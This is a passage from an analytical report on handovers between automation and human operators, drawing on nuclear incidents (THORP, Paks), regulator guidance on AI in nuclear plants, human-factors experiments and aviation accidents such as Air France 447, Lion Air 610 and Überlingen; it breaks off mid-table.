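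Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, note that under the plant's safety case, staff were expected to detect such a leak within a few days, mainly in two ways. A gauge measured the liquid in the sump, a low point in the floor where leaks would collect, and supervisors were supposed to respond to its alarms. The laboratory was also supposed to analyse a sample from the sump every three months, and uranium in it would mean a leak.

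The gauge needed a little acid in the sump to work, but adding the right amount was difficult, so it had been in low alarm 85 percent of the time since 2000. Supervisors paid less attention to low alarms than to high ones, and the safety case also gave them less weight. When the sump filled with fuel, the gauge did not show it. Livens and Bodel blame a stuck float, while the company's inquiry blamed a wrong air-flow setting, probably left by earlier maintenance. The maintenance instructions did not require anyone to check the float.

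Sampling failed differently, because the plant's staff usually did nothing when a container came back empty. The laboratory's sampling team asked for samples on schedule and told the staff about the empty containers. Between mid-November 2003 and April 2005, only one attempt produced a sample from the sump under the broken pipe, and that sample contained uranium.

Nuclear Engineering International, in an earlier account of the company's inquiry, reports that the computer link between the laboratory and the plant was down, so the laboratory faxed that result for somebody to type in. Nobody typed it in until the company discovered the leak, almost eight months later. Other signs were neglected in a similar way.

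| Date | Sign of a leak | What staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 grams of uranium per litre in the sump under the tank | Laboratory faxed the result; nobody entered it |
| 26 November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a second sump in the same cell | Nothing on record |
| 15 January 2005 | Sump level rose 8 cm and the cell warmed by 3°C | Nothing on record; operators did not normally monitor the temperature |
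| 24 February 2005 | About 60 grams per litre in the second sump | Nothing on record |
| 17 March 2005 | 3 percent of the material from one batch of work was missing | Accountants suspected an error in the calculation |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Two more batches were short, by 3.9 and 9 percent | Managers asked for a camera inspection |

The accountants who finally found the leak were responsible for showing that nobody had diverted nuclear material to weapons, not for detecting leaks. A 3 percent shortfall was large compared with their normal margin of 0.45 percent, but everyone the company's inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss of that size must be a paperwork error. The operations managers did not hear of the accountants' concern until the third bad result. Even then, they did not know why somebody wanted a camera inspection, and they postponed it until after the weekend.

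Supervisors had instructions for the alarms, and the plant's staff had a sampling schedule. But the regulator found teams confused about who monitored the plant's safety data and who looked for trends in it. Some of the people who could have done this had never learned to use the software. There was a responsibility gap because, although someone was responsible for each measurement, in practice nobody was responsible for determining whether the cell was leaking.

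The cell contained the leaked liquid, and nobody was hurt. The cell could hold 250 cubic metres, three times what had leaked. The regulator was less reassured about the risk of an accidental chain reaction, because it could not be certain that all the preventive measures would have worked. The company pleaded guilty to breaching its licence and was fined £500,000.

Leaks had gone unnoticed at Sellafield before. In 1998 THORP staff discovered one in another cell, and an internal inquiry made 28 recommendations, mostly about sumps and their gauges. The company kept no formal record of how far it had implemented them. Hansard (1980), the record of the British parliament, describes an older leak at the same site, then called Windscale. Liquid overflowed from a tank into a sump that staff had not emptied as instructed. Unlike THORP's cell, the building did not contain the leak, and contamination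 reached the soil at least three metres below the ground.

The THORP plant stopped reprocessing in 2018, but its radioactive material still has to be contained. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026), was satisfied with the plant's arrangements for leaks but not with its inspection and maintenance. A drone had examined the inside of only the first 15 metres of a 500-metre pipe bridge.

### Paks 2: fuel left in a contractor's tank

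At Unit 2 of the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary, responsibilities were divided between the plant and a contractor, rather than within one company as at THORP. Deposits had built up on the reactor's fuel, and the plant had the French-German company Framatome ANP remove them during a maintenance shutdown in April 2003. Framatome designed, built and ran the cleaning tank. According to Modern Power Systems, the company had already cleaned five batches of fuel without trouble.

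The tank stood deep under water in a pit next to the reactor. Water had to keep circulating through the tank while it held fuel, because the fuel gave off decay heat.

Framatome finished cleaning a sixth batch, of 30 fuel assemblies, at about 4 p.m. on 10 April. The crane needed to lift the tank's lid was in use on the reactor, so the fuel stayed in the tank. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Framatome's specialists kept the water circulating to hold the tank at 37°C. The first sign of damage to the fuel was radioactive gas from the tank, according to the NEA's *OECD-IAEA Paks Fuel Project*. A camera later showed that most of the assemblies had oxidised heavily and broken into pieces, because of inadequate cooling.

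Nuclear Engineering International's *Too hot to handle* describes several attempts to lift the lid before one succeeded on 16 April, allowing the first inspection. All 30 assemblies were damaged. The authorities then raised the event to level 3 on the seven-level international scale, the same level as the THORP leak. Some radioactive material escaped, but *Determination of the root cause of the serious incident at Paks NPP* describes the effect on the environment as negligible.

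Cleaning and cooling the fuel went together until the cleaning ended, but the fuel still needed cooling afterward. The contractor was then looking after hot fuel with equipment meant for cleaning it, while the plant controlled the crane that could end the wait. The delay affected the safety of the fuel, but one side saw it as a scheduling matter.

The Hungarian government asked the IAEA to review the accident. The IAEA's team concluded that the plant, Framatome and the Hungarian regulator shared responsibility, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The team also found that there had been too much reliance on the contractor, and that neither the plant nor the regulator had been cautious enough in assessing what it called an "unproven fuel cleaning system". A plant that uses a contractor still needs somebody who understands the equipment well enough to know when its cooling is failing.

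### AI for remote handling, waste sorting and dose control

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC), discusses using AI to handle radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves fixed into its wall. An AI system, presumably working through a robot arm, could spare human operators the radiation, but it might also damage the box and let material out. The regulators think this risk "may be negligible" compared with the radiation dose avoided, but they advise designers to plan how to recover when the AI fails.

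Recovery can decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a team doing the work by hand receives a combined dose of 40 millisieverts a year. A robot takes over, but it gets stuck 12 times a year, and freeing it costs the staff 2 millisieverts each time. Once in 50 years it breaks the box and people receive a combined 500 millisieverts. On average:

dose saved = 40 − (12 × 2) − (500 / 50) = 6 millisieverts a year

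If the robot gets stuck only twice a year, the saving rises to 26. These figures are invented, but they show how frequent small recoveries can use up most of the benefit, so the damage to the box may not be the main problem. The staff who carry out these recoveries will also have had less practice at handling the material than the operators they replaced.

The robot may also fail to take over everything the operators did. An operator working through the gloves can notice a small tear, a loose seal or a spill. A program trained to move containers will not detect these problems unless its designers include that function. The regulators' comparison of risk and benefit therefore needs to list what the operators were checking, as well as their doses. Without that list, the robot can move containers correctly while nobody monitors the containment.

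AI could also sort waste, for example by recognising items on a conveyor and choosing a drum for each. The danger is that a mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. A wrongly set feedwater valve changes the water level within minutes, but the drum from Los Alamos did not react until weeks later, when it was already underground at another site. Suppose an AI sorts 200 items a day and puts one in every 1,000 in the wrong drum. If a bad drum takes 70 days to cause trouble, the AI will have made about 14 mistakes by the time the first one has any visible effect.

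Checking a random sample would not help much. If a person inspects one item in 20, they will take 100 days on average to find the first mistake. It would be better to check every drum for the few combinations of material that can react dangerously. A simple fixed rule could do this, in line with the regulators' advice to use the simplest suitable technology alongside AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm.

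An AI program might predict the radiation along a route and tell workers how long they can stay. If it predicts 0.2 millisieverts an hour, half an hour of work gives a dose of 0.1 millisieverts. If somebody has moved a shield and the true rate is 2 millisieverts an hour, the dose is ten times higher. A personal alarm dosimeter would warn the worker, provided its alarm limits aren't based on the same mistaken prediction. The technician who used to measure the area before each job might have noticed the missing shield. If the plant drops that check because the AI's predictions are usually good, it gives up the duty without formally transferring it.

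The regulators point out that people have less time to correct an AI that acts on its own, but with waste and containment, lack of time is often not the problem. Staff at THORP had almost eight months after the first positive sample, but nobody was expected to put the evidence together. AI looks well suited to that task. On 15 January 2005, a program that tracked every measurement could have connected the rising sump level with the rising temperature, which operators did not normally monitor.

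But it would have inherited some of the plant's problems. The clearest evidence, the August sample, was on a fax, not in the plant's data. A program trained on the sump gauge's history would have learned to treat a low alarm as normal, because the gauge had been in low alarm most of the time. At WIPP, a program trained on the staff's past decisions might have learned to dismiss the alarm as a fault, as they did.

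A correct warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. THORP's accountants calculated on 17 March that 3 percent of a batch was missing, and an independent check confirmed the figure, but the plant kept running for another 33 days.

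## Can an operator who has been watching take over in time?

Staff at THORP had almost eight months to find a leak, while the operators at Arkansas had 38 seconds to stop a rise in power. Most control room handovers fall between the two. An operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it in the time available.

The slowest of these steps varies by accident. At Rancho Seco, acting took longest because staff had to close the steam valves by hand, so acting faster would have helped. At Three Mile Island, diagnosis took longest. The crew only had to close one valve but did not know it, so acting faster would have made no difference.

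An operator who has been watching a machine is at a disadvantage when taking over. Someone who controls a valve by hand can tell that something is wrong when the water level stops responding as it did a minute ago. An operator who is only watching doesn't get that feedback, and the controller may have masked the fault by compensating for it, as in the earlier example of the worn feedwater pump.

### The first 30 minutes

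Nuclear designers deal with this partly by not relying on operators early in an accident. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells British inspectors to expect safety systems to start automatically after a fast-acting fault and to need no human help for about 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when the plant indicates to the operator that a safety system is needed. Western European regulators have a similar rule for reactors but count from the fault.

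Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault, and analysts estimate that the crew needs 12 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The crew would be ready at minute 13, but analysts cannot assume in the safety case that they will act before minute 31. If the action takes five minutes, the crew finishes at minute 36, four minutes before the safety system's minute-40 deadline to start. If detection, diagnosis and planning take 35 minutes instead of 12, the crew finishes at minute 41, which is too late, and the designers have to automate the action or give the crew more time.

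The 30-minute rule requires designers to install safety systems with enough capacity, such as a big enough water tank, to work unaided for that long. It also reflects a belief that people make the most errors just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a study of how long operators need.

During the half hour, operators may start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to turn down a correctly working system while its protection signal is still active. At Three Mile Island, this rule would have stopped the operators from cutting back the emergency cooling while the signal was active.

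ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, might get credit for a much faster response because the driver is already in control, can easily recognize the few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. If a machine drove the crane and the same person only watched, the first reason would no longer apply.

Work outside the control room takes longer, and IAEA guidance gives 60 minutes as an example of the minimum time to assume. The crew at Rancho Seco restored power to the control system after 26 minutes, before a safety case written to these rules could have relied on any of their actions.

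American practice is less uniform. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions require. An earlier edition set minimum times that a design had to allow before its safety analysis could count on an operator to act. The Society warned that plants should not use these minimums to determine how long operators actually take.

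Some American plants do count on operators to act within the first half hour. NRC (2008) commented on an industry paper that listed examples, including plants where operators must start emergency feedwater or stop the reactor coolant pumps in less than 15 minutes. The paper mainly considered an accident that coincides with a fault shared by several digital safety channels. Using a method based on the American standard, it divided the response into indication, diagnosis and manipulation, and allowed at least one minute for each manipulation. It proposed that operators who received two separate alarms could diagnose the problem in about the time allowed for one manipulation. Opening two valves and starting a pump would also count as one manipulation if the controls were on the same screen, so the crew could finish about two minutes after the alarm.

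The NRC's staff doubted this. They pointed out that such a fault would set off a cascade of alarms, which would delay detection and diagnosis. They also asked whether several of the times in the paper were measured from the fault or from the alarm, which matters a lot if the whole response is supposed to take two minutes.

The NRC considered a time criterion that might have required plants to automate more of these actions. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency identified the issue in 1978 and closed it in 2000 without new requirements. Its staff had concluded that better training, better emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern.

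Passive designs, which cool the reactor by means such as gravity and natural circulation, can give operators much more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action. The extra time helps only if the passive system is working, and staff at Fukushima wrongly believed that their isolation condenser was.

The 30-minute rule covers safety systems, not everyday control. An AI that runs the feedwater could still give the operator only two minutes' notice to take over, as long as nothing worse than a reactor trip happens if nobody responds. But a plant that follows the rule has to stay safe even if the operator doesn't respond for half an hour.

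### What the time-reliability formula leaves out

Analysts who estimate how often people fail at a task sometimes use this formula:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(T/T50)/σ]

T is the time window, T50 is the time by which half of all crews have responded, and σ measures how much crews differ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets to the share of crews that respond in time. The formula assumes that the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve, so a few crews take much longer than the rest.

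With invented values of T50 = 60 seconds and σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of crews would respond between 33 and 109 seconds after the first sign of trouble. For a window of 38 seconds, as at Arkansas, ln(38/60)/0.6 is −0.76 and Φ(−0.76) is 0.22, so 78 percent of crews would be too late. For a window of 30 minutes, ln(1800/60)/0.6 is 5.67 and the chance of failure is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 140 million.

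The second figure is not credible because the formula only fits crews that will all eventually find the right response and differ only in speed. A crew that has misunderstood the plant's condition may never find it, and may use the extra time to take more wrong actions. The crew at Three Mile Island thought the reactor had too much water, and still thought so after two hours of further readings.

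A simple correction adds a chance m that the crew misdiagnoses the problem and does not recover:

P(failure) = m + (1 − m) × P(no response in time)

For its estimates in *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 demands later. These figures from the early 1980s are assumptions rather than measurements, but they are far more believable than one in 140 million. The table uses the lower rate for m throughout.

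| Time window | Chance of failure, formula alone | With a misdiagnosis rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 seconds | 78% | 78% |
| 2 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 minutes | 0.006% | 0.11% |
| 30 minutes | 0.0000007% | 0.10% |

In this example, extending the window from two minutes to five prevents most of the failures, but extending it from 10 minutes to 30 makes almost no difference. In practice, the extra time would help somewhat by letting a colleague or the next shift question the diagnosis, but that requires an independent person or new evidence as well as time.

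The formula is also unreliable for long time windows because its result is very sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the chance of failure at 30 minutes is more than ten thousand times higher, rising from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to about 8 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who has timed a few dozen crews cannot know σ precisely enough to tell which figure is right.

Suppose passive monitoring raises the median response time from 60 to 90 seconds. Under the formula, the share of crews that respond too late rises from 12 to 32 percent with a two-minute window, but only from 0.006 to 0.08 percent with a ten-minute window. Even 0.08 percent is below the assumed misdiagnosis rate, so a slower start is mainly a problem for fast handovers. But if watching also makes operators more likely to misdiagnose a fault, a longer window will not solve that problem.

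### Laboratory experiments on watching and taking over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then expect a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. This operator gets less practice than one who does the task every day, yet has to handle the hardest cases.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument by giving people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice, to help them. MITRE lists the five levels of automation they used, from a person working alone to a system that decides and acts by itself. After the expert system failed, people decided more slowly where their situation awareness had been low. Situation awareness means a correct grasp of what is happening now and where it is heading. Endsley and Kiris thought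 people lost it because they had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested automating decisions separately from automating actions. Automating the actions improved performance most while everything worked, but people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This suggests that a machine can help with some decisions without leaving its operator unaware of the situation.

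In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare highly automated systems to tall trees, which fall harder. Their idea is that more automation makes routine work easier and better but makes people do worse when the automation fails. Several of them had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

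| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- |
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |

The averages support the idea, but results varied between experiments. Nine experiments measured how well people performed after a failure, and in five of them more automation made performance worse. Eleven measured situation awareness, which fell with more automation in five, showed no effect in four and rose in two. The correlations also give only the direction of an effect, so a designer cannot use them to work out whether a supervisor needs five more seconds or five more minutes.

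The meta-analysis found the greatest harm when automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions. In the six experiments where it did, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured that performance. The conclusion makes sense, since choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation, but two experiments are too few to support it.

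Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and say that few existed at the time.

### Experiments in nuclear simulators

Research on nuclear tasks has produced conflicting results. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, had 20 students respond to a simulated leak in a steam generator tube. They were all studying nuclear engineering or related subjects, but none had operated a plant. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student handled the accident with three kinds of procedure, in random order:

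- Paper instructions.
- The same instructions on a screen, with links between procedures and to the control displays.
- A computer-based procedure that also brought up the readings and controls needed for each step.

The students performed best with the computer-based procedure, scoring 21.9 points higher than with paper, and reported the lowest mental load. But their situation awareness was worse. The researchers paused each run once, at a random moment, and asked questions about the plant. The students' overall score on these questions was 0.165 lower than with paper, probably about one more wrong answer in every six. They were worse at saying what the readings were and predicting what would happen next, but about equally good at explaining what the readings meant.

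Qing and colleagues suggest that the computer-based procedure drew the students' attention to one screen and away from the other three. This narrower focus may be fine while the procedure suits the accident, but it could be dangerous if the operator suddenly has to manage without the procedure. The experiment gives some reason to expect poor takeovers, but it did not test any, because the computer never failed and never controlled the plant.

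Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) came to doubt that there is a trade-off after re-examining four studies in realistic simulators, most of them done at the Halden research centre in Norway. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to 50 percent power. Operators had to help when something failed, although they were not used to automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers searched the results for cases in which an operator had lost track of events and found 17 probable ones, against 127 in which the operators seemed to be following. After plant experts reviewed the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

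Of the four studies, this one comes closest to a takeover from an AI that runs a plant. But it mainly compared displays, staffing arrangements and scenarios, not amounts of automation, so it can show that operators coped, but not that they coped as well as a crew that had been controlling the plant by hand.

In a French simulator study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. Jamieson and Skraaning note that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

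The best-known result comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Their situation awareness improved as support increased, the opposite of what Qing and colleagues later found with students. More support did not worsen the crews' performance after failures.

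Wickens and colleagues argue that this experiment was not a fair test, for several reasons:

- A plant valve failed, while the computerized procedure system kept working. Support that keeps working could be expected to help people deal with a broken valve.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
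- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- The operators' own ratings showed more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, as the trade-off predicts.

The first objection is the most serious for understanding handovers, because an experiment in which the automation keeps working cannot show how people take over from it. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, a talk at Halden, Skraaning (2024) counted it as an automation failure if equipment such as a valve breaks and the automation carries on without detecting it. Operators need to take over whether a controller has stopped or is running but doing the wrong thing, though they may find the second harder to notice.

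The dispute over takeovers by professional crews is unresolved. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the laboratory evidence for such crews is thin. By their count, four experiments in the meta-analysis used military or professional participants in complex tasks. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. That single result is weak evidence that professional crews are safe from the problem.

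### Why students and crews may give different results

Licensed operators know how a plant normally behaves, so they can infer a lot from a few readings. They also work in crews, where one person can watch the whole plant while another follows a procedure. Computer support that takes over routine searching may free an experienced operator to think about the plant, whereas a student has less knowledge to draw on. This could explain why situation awareness fell in one study and rose in the other, although the two studies also measured it differently.

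Realistic simulators can make a real effect of automation hard to detect, because their scenarios are long and varied and crews approach them in different ways. A simple laboratory task removes most of this variation and can reveal a small effect, but that effect may not matter much in a control room. Realistic scenarios are also hard to classify by how automated they are. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to do this for six scenarios and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on how they did the calculation.

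The NRC uses experiments with licensed operators at Halden, records of training sessions and studies of novices. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from the NRC's test facility, concludes that students can stand in for operators in identifying workload-related safety concerns. This finding is useful for comparing displays, but it does not show that students and operators recover from failed automation in the same way.

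Both kinds of experiment also leave out the boredom of a real control room. A participant in an afternoon laboratory session has good reason to expect that something will go wrong, whereas a supervisor on a night shift may have watched the same controller work correctly for six months. Neither kind of experiment would detect a loss of vigilance that takes months to develop.

To settle the argument, researchers would need to have licensed crews supervise a controller for a long time and then make the controller itself fail. They would need to time each part of the takeover separately and compare the times with those of crews who had been in manual control. Skraaning gave a talk on a series of experiments that partly meet these requirements, but reported no results. Single operators use a simulator of a small reactor in which, for example, the automation masks a fault, continues toward its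 goal without detecting that equipment has failed, or works against another automatic system.

None of the experiments described here used a learned controller. Their results apply to one to the extent that the operator still has to watch for a long time and then act quickly. They provide little evidence about how much harder it is to diagnose a controller whose rule nobody wrote down.

### Skills and trust

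The IAEA's expert group warned in 1992 that operators lose skills they do not use. Automation makes this worse because it gives them fewer chances to practise. If a controller needs an unplanned takeover once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew handles one about every five years, so almost all of its practice has to come from a simulator.

Simulator training works best for faults instructors know about. ONR notes that operators' experience of accidents beyond the plant's design may come only from emergency exercises and a few sessions on simulators with limited models. If the plant uses a learned controller, the simulator would also need to run the same version of it, since retraining can change how the controller behaves.

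Practice also has to include noticing that a takeover is needed. Operators who always know that an exercise is about to begin can become very good at moving valves without getting better at recognizing when they need to. An instructor could instead make the controller drift slowly off target during an exercise about something else.

Trust affects whether operators use their skills. Qing and colleagues describe misuse, or relying on a machine that performs worse than the person would, and disuse, or rejecting one that performs better. An operator who trusts the controller too much will take over late or not at all, while one who trusts it too little will interrupt it when it is working well.

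A controller's average success rate is a poor guide to how far to trust it. Suppose a controller makes the right decision 99.5 percent of the time in familiar conditions but only half the time in unfamiliar ones. If one situation in 100 is unfamiliar, its overall success rate is:

0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 99%

An operator who is right 95 percent of the time in both kinds of situation should leave this controller alone when conditions are familiar and take over when they are not. Telling the operator that the controller is "99 percent reliable" would encourage the wrong decision in unfamiliar conditions. Months of watching it work would have the same effect, since nearly everything the operator saw would be familiar.

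Designers can also cause misplaced trust. According to Skraaning, they can encourage misuse by presenting automation as more capable than it is, and disuse by installing automation that operators cannot depend on. Constant false takeover requests would also encourage disuse.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation because they cannot see what it is doing, better displays should help. Engineers call this transparency, but use the word in two opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing-into" transparency, which shows operators the automation's goals and actions, from "seeing-through" transparency, which makes the automation so unobtrusive that people feel they are working directly on the task. A specification that requires only "transparent automation"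 could therefore lead to a display full of explanations or to no display at all.

To take over, operators need to understand what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making this visible helped when the automation controlled individual plant components. But the benefits did not appear in their third experiment, in which automation carried out the steps of a procedure. This is a concern for AI, because operators have more to understand when a program runs a whole procedure or plant than when a controller moves one valve.

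The benefit might disappear in practice because an operator may not have time during a takeover to read everything about what a more complex program is doing. A display can show that a controller has opened a valve to 70 percent because the flow is low, and an operator can read that in a second or two. A program that carries out a procedure has a goal, a current step, conditions for the next step and reasons for skipping others, all of which take longer to read.

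The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, a leading theory of transparency from US military research on decision aids, has also had mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests and found that more transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but had weak or inconsistent effects on workload and situation awareness. Designers had also interpreted the model in different ways, so it was hard to tell whether a poor result came from the theory or the display. The reviewers considered it premature to treat the model as validated.

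With a learned controller, designers also have to decide what a truthful explanation would be. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, discusses ways to explain AI alongside trust. A plausible explanation that does not match what actually caused the controller's action could raise the operator's trust without improving their diagnosis. It would be safer to show the recent history of valve positions, control rod movements and changes in the controller's targets, because the plant can record these directly.

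### Sharing the work as conditions change

Another approach is to keep operators from watching for too long. In adaptive automation, the division of work between operator and automation changes while the plant is running, for example when the operator is overloaded or performing poorly. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that this approach generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators recognize and recover from automation failures.

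The same method could preserve skills if the machine regularly returned a task to the operator during quiet periods. An operator might control the feedwater by hand for an hour each week, with the automatic controller ready to resume. This would provide practice on the real plant, though the plant would produce somewhat less power if the operator controlled the water level less smoothly.

But every change in the division of work is another handover. A program that gives one task back each week and takes it over again an hour later creates 104 handovers a year, where there might otherwise have been one or two. These handovers would be planned and easy, but somebody would still need to confirm who has control each time.

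Triggers based on workload are riskier. They are most likely to activate during an emergency, when a busy operator may not notice that the machine has taken over the feedwater. The operator might then adjust the same valve, or later assume that the machine is still handling a task it has handed back. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. A good crew member says "I have the feedwater" and waits for an answer, but an operator who is too busy to control the feedwater may also be too busy to reply.

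## What do aviation and road vehicles show about failed handovers?

When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic at 02:10:05 on 1 June 2009, one of the pilots said, "I have the controls," which is how a good crew announces a handover. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

Recorders in aircraft and test cars time a handover to the second, so investigators can often tell exactly where it went wrong. Three of the four cases here come from aviation and involved conventional automation. The fourth, a car Uber was testing in Arizona, is closer to AI because its software had to recognise objects on the road and predict their movements.

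### Air France 447: a stable aircraft and a surprised crew

The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The aircraft was still stable then, according to France's accident investigators, the BEA. The procedure for lost airspeed relies on a suitable nose angle and thrust, but neither of the two copilots in the cockpit called for the procedure.

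The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed. His colleague noticed and asked him several times to descend, but he did not correct the climb enough. A continuous stall warning, which meant that the wings were about to lose their lift, began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

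The speed on the left-hand display had already recovered, after being wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilot flying sat on the right, and his colleague tried to help by switching the right-hand display to another source. The original source was about to recover, so the switch made that display show a false speed for longer.

The stall warning also misled the crew. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that triggered it as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

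The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the disconnection to find the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute. His two colleagues told him they had tried everything. Just before he arrived, the other copilot had taken over the controls, and the pilot flying had taken them back almost at once without saying so. Although there had been a clear announcement of who was flying at the start, the two copilots had ended up struggling for control.

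The BEA found that neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude. It also criticised the safety case's assumption that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The crew did neither, and each failure made the other worse.

A second handover failed that night, though it did not cause the crash. The flight was due to pass from Brazilian to Senegalese air traffic control at about 02:20. The Brazilian controller assumed that his colleague in Dakar would call if the aircraft had not made contact within three minutes of its expected time. The Dakar controller was waiting to hear from a third centre, Sal. Nobody raised the alarm until Madrid did at 08:22.

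### The 737 MAX: an automatic function the pilots did not know about

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) took control without the pilots asking for it. It moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned it.

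On 28 October 2018, technicians replaced this sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new one had an error of 21 degrees, which their test did not reveal. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric trim, which moves the tail surface. After landing, they reported several faults but not that they had used this switch. The next morning's crew took over the aircraft with the same fault, without being told that switching off the trim had stopped MCAS, which was the information that would have helped them most.

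That crew took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Starting at 06:25:27, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time, the pilots, usually the captain, trimmed it back up. While this was happening, the first officer was talking to air traffic control and working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not deal with the main problem.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, and six seconds later the first officer replied, "I have control." MCAS then moved the tail in five bursts totaling about 24 seconds, while the first officer's corrections totaled only about 10 seconds. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, and he was soon pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force. The recording ended one minute after he accepted control.

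He probably did not know how much the captain had been trimming. This resembles the earlier xenon example, in which an operator takes over without knowing what the controller has been compensating for. Lion Air 610 was also a case of double control, because the pilots and MCAS were moving the same surface in opposite directions.

According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed less than five months later, six minutes after take-off. It too had a false reading of the wing's angle. Boeing then changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing, which had an interest in reassuring customers, said this would prevent such conditions "from ever happening again". The changes address the double control directly,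 because pilots can now counteract MCAS. Boeing also made revisions to the manuals and training that crews had needed before the crashes.

### Überlingen: two instructions and no agreed order of priority

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a last-resort collision avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, gives the times of that night's events.

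| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the crew to climb, as they begin to descend | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they do |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | – |
| 21:35:19 | – | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
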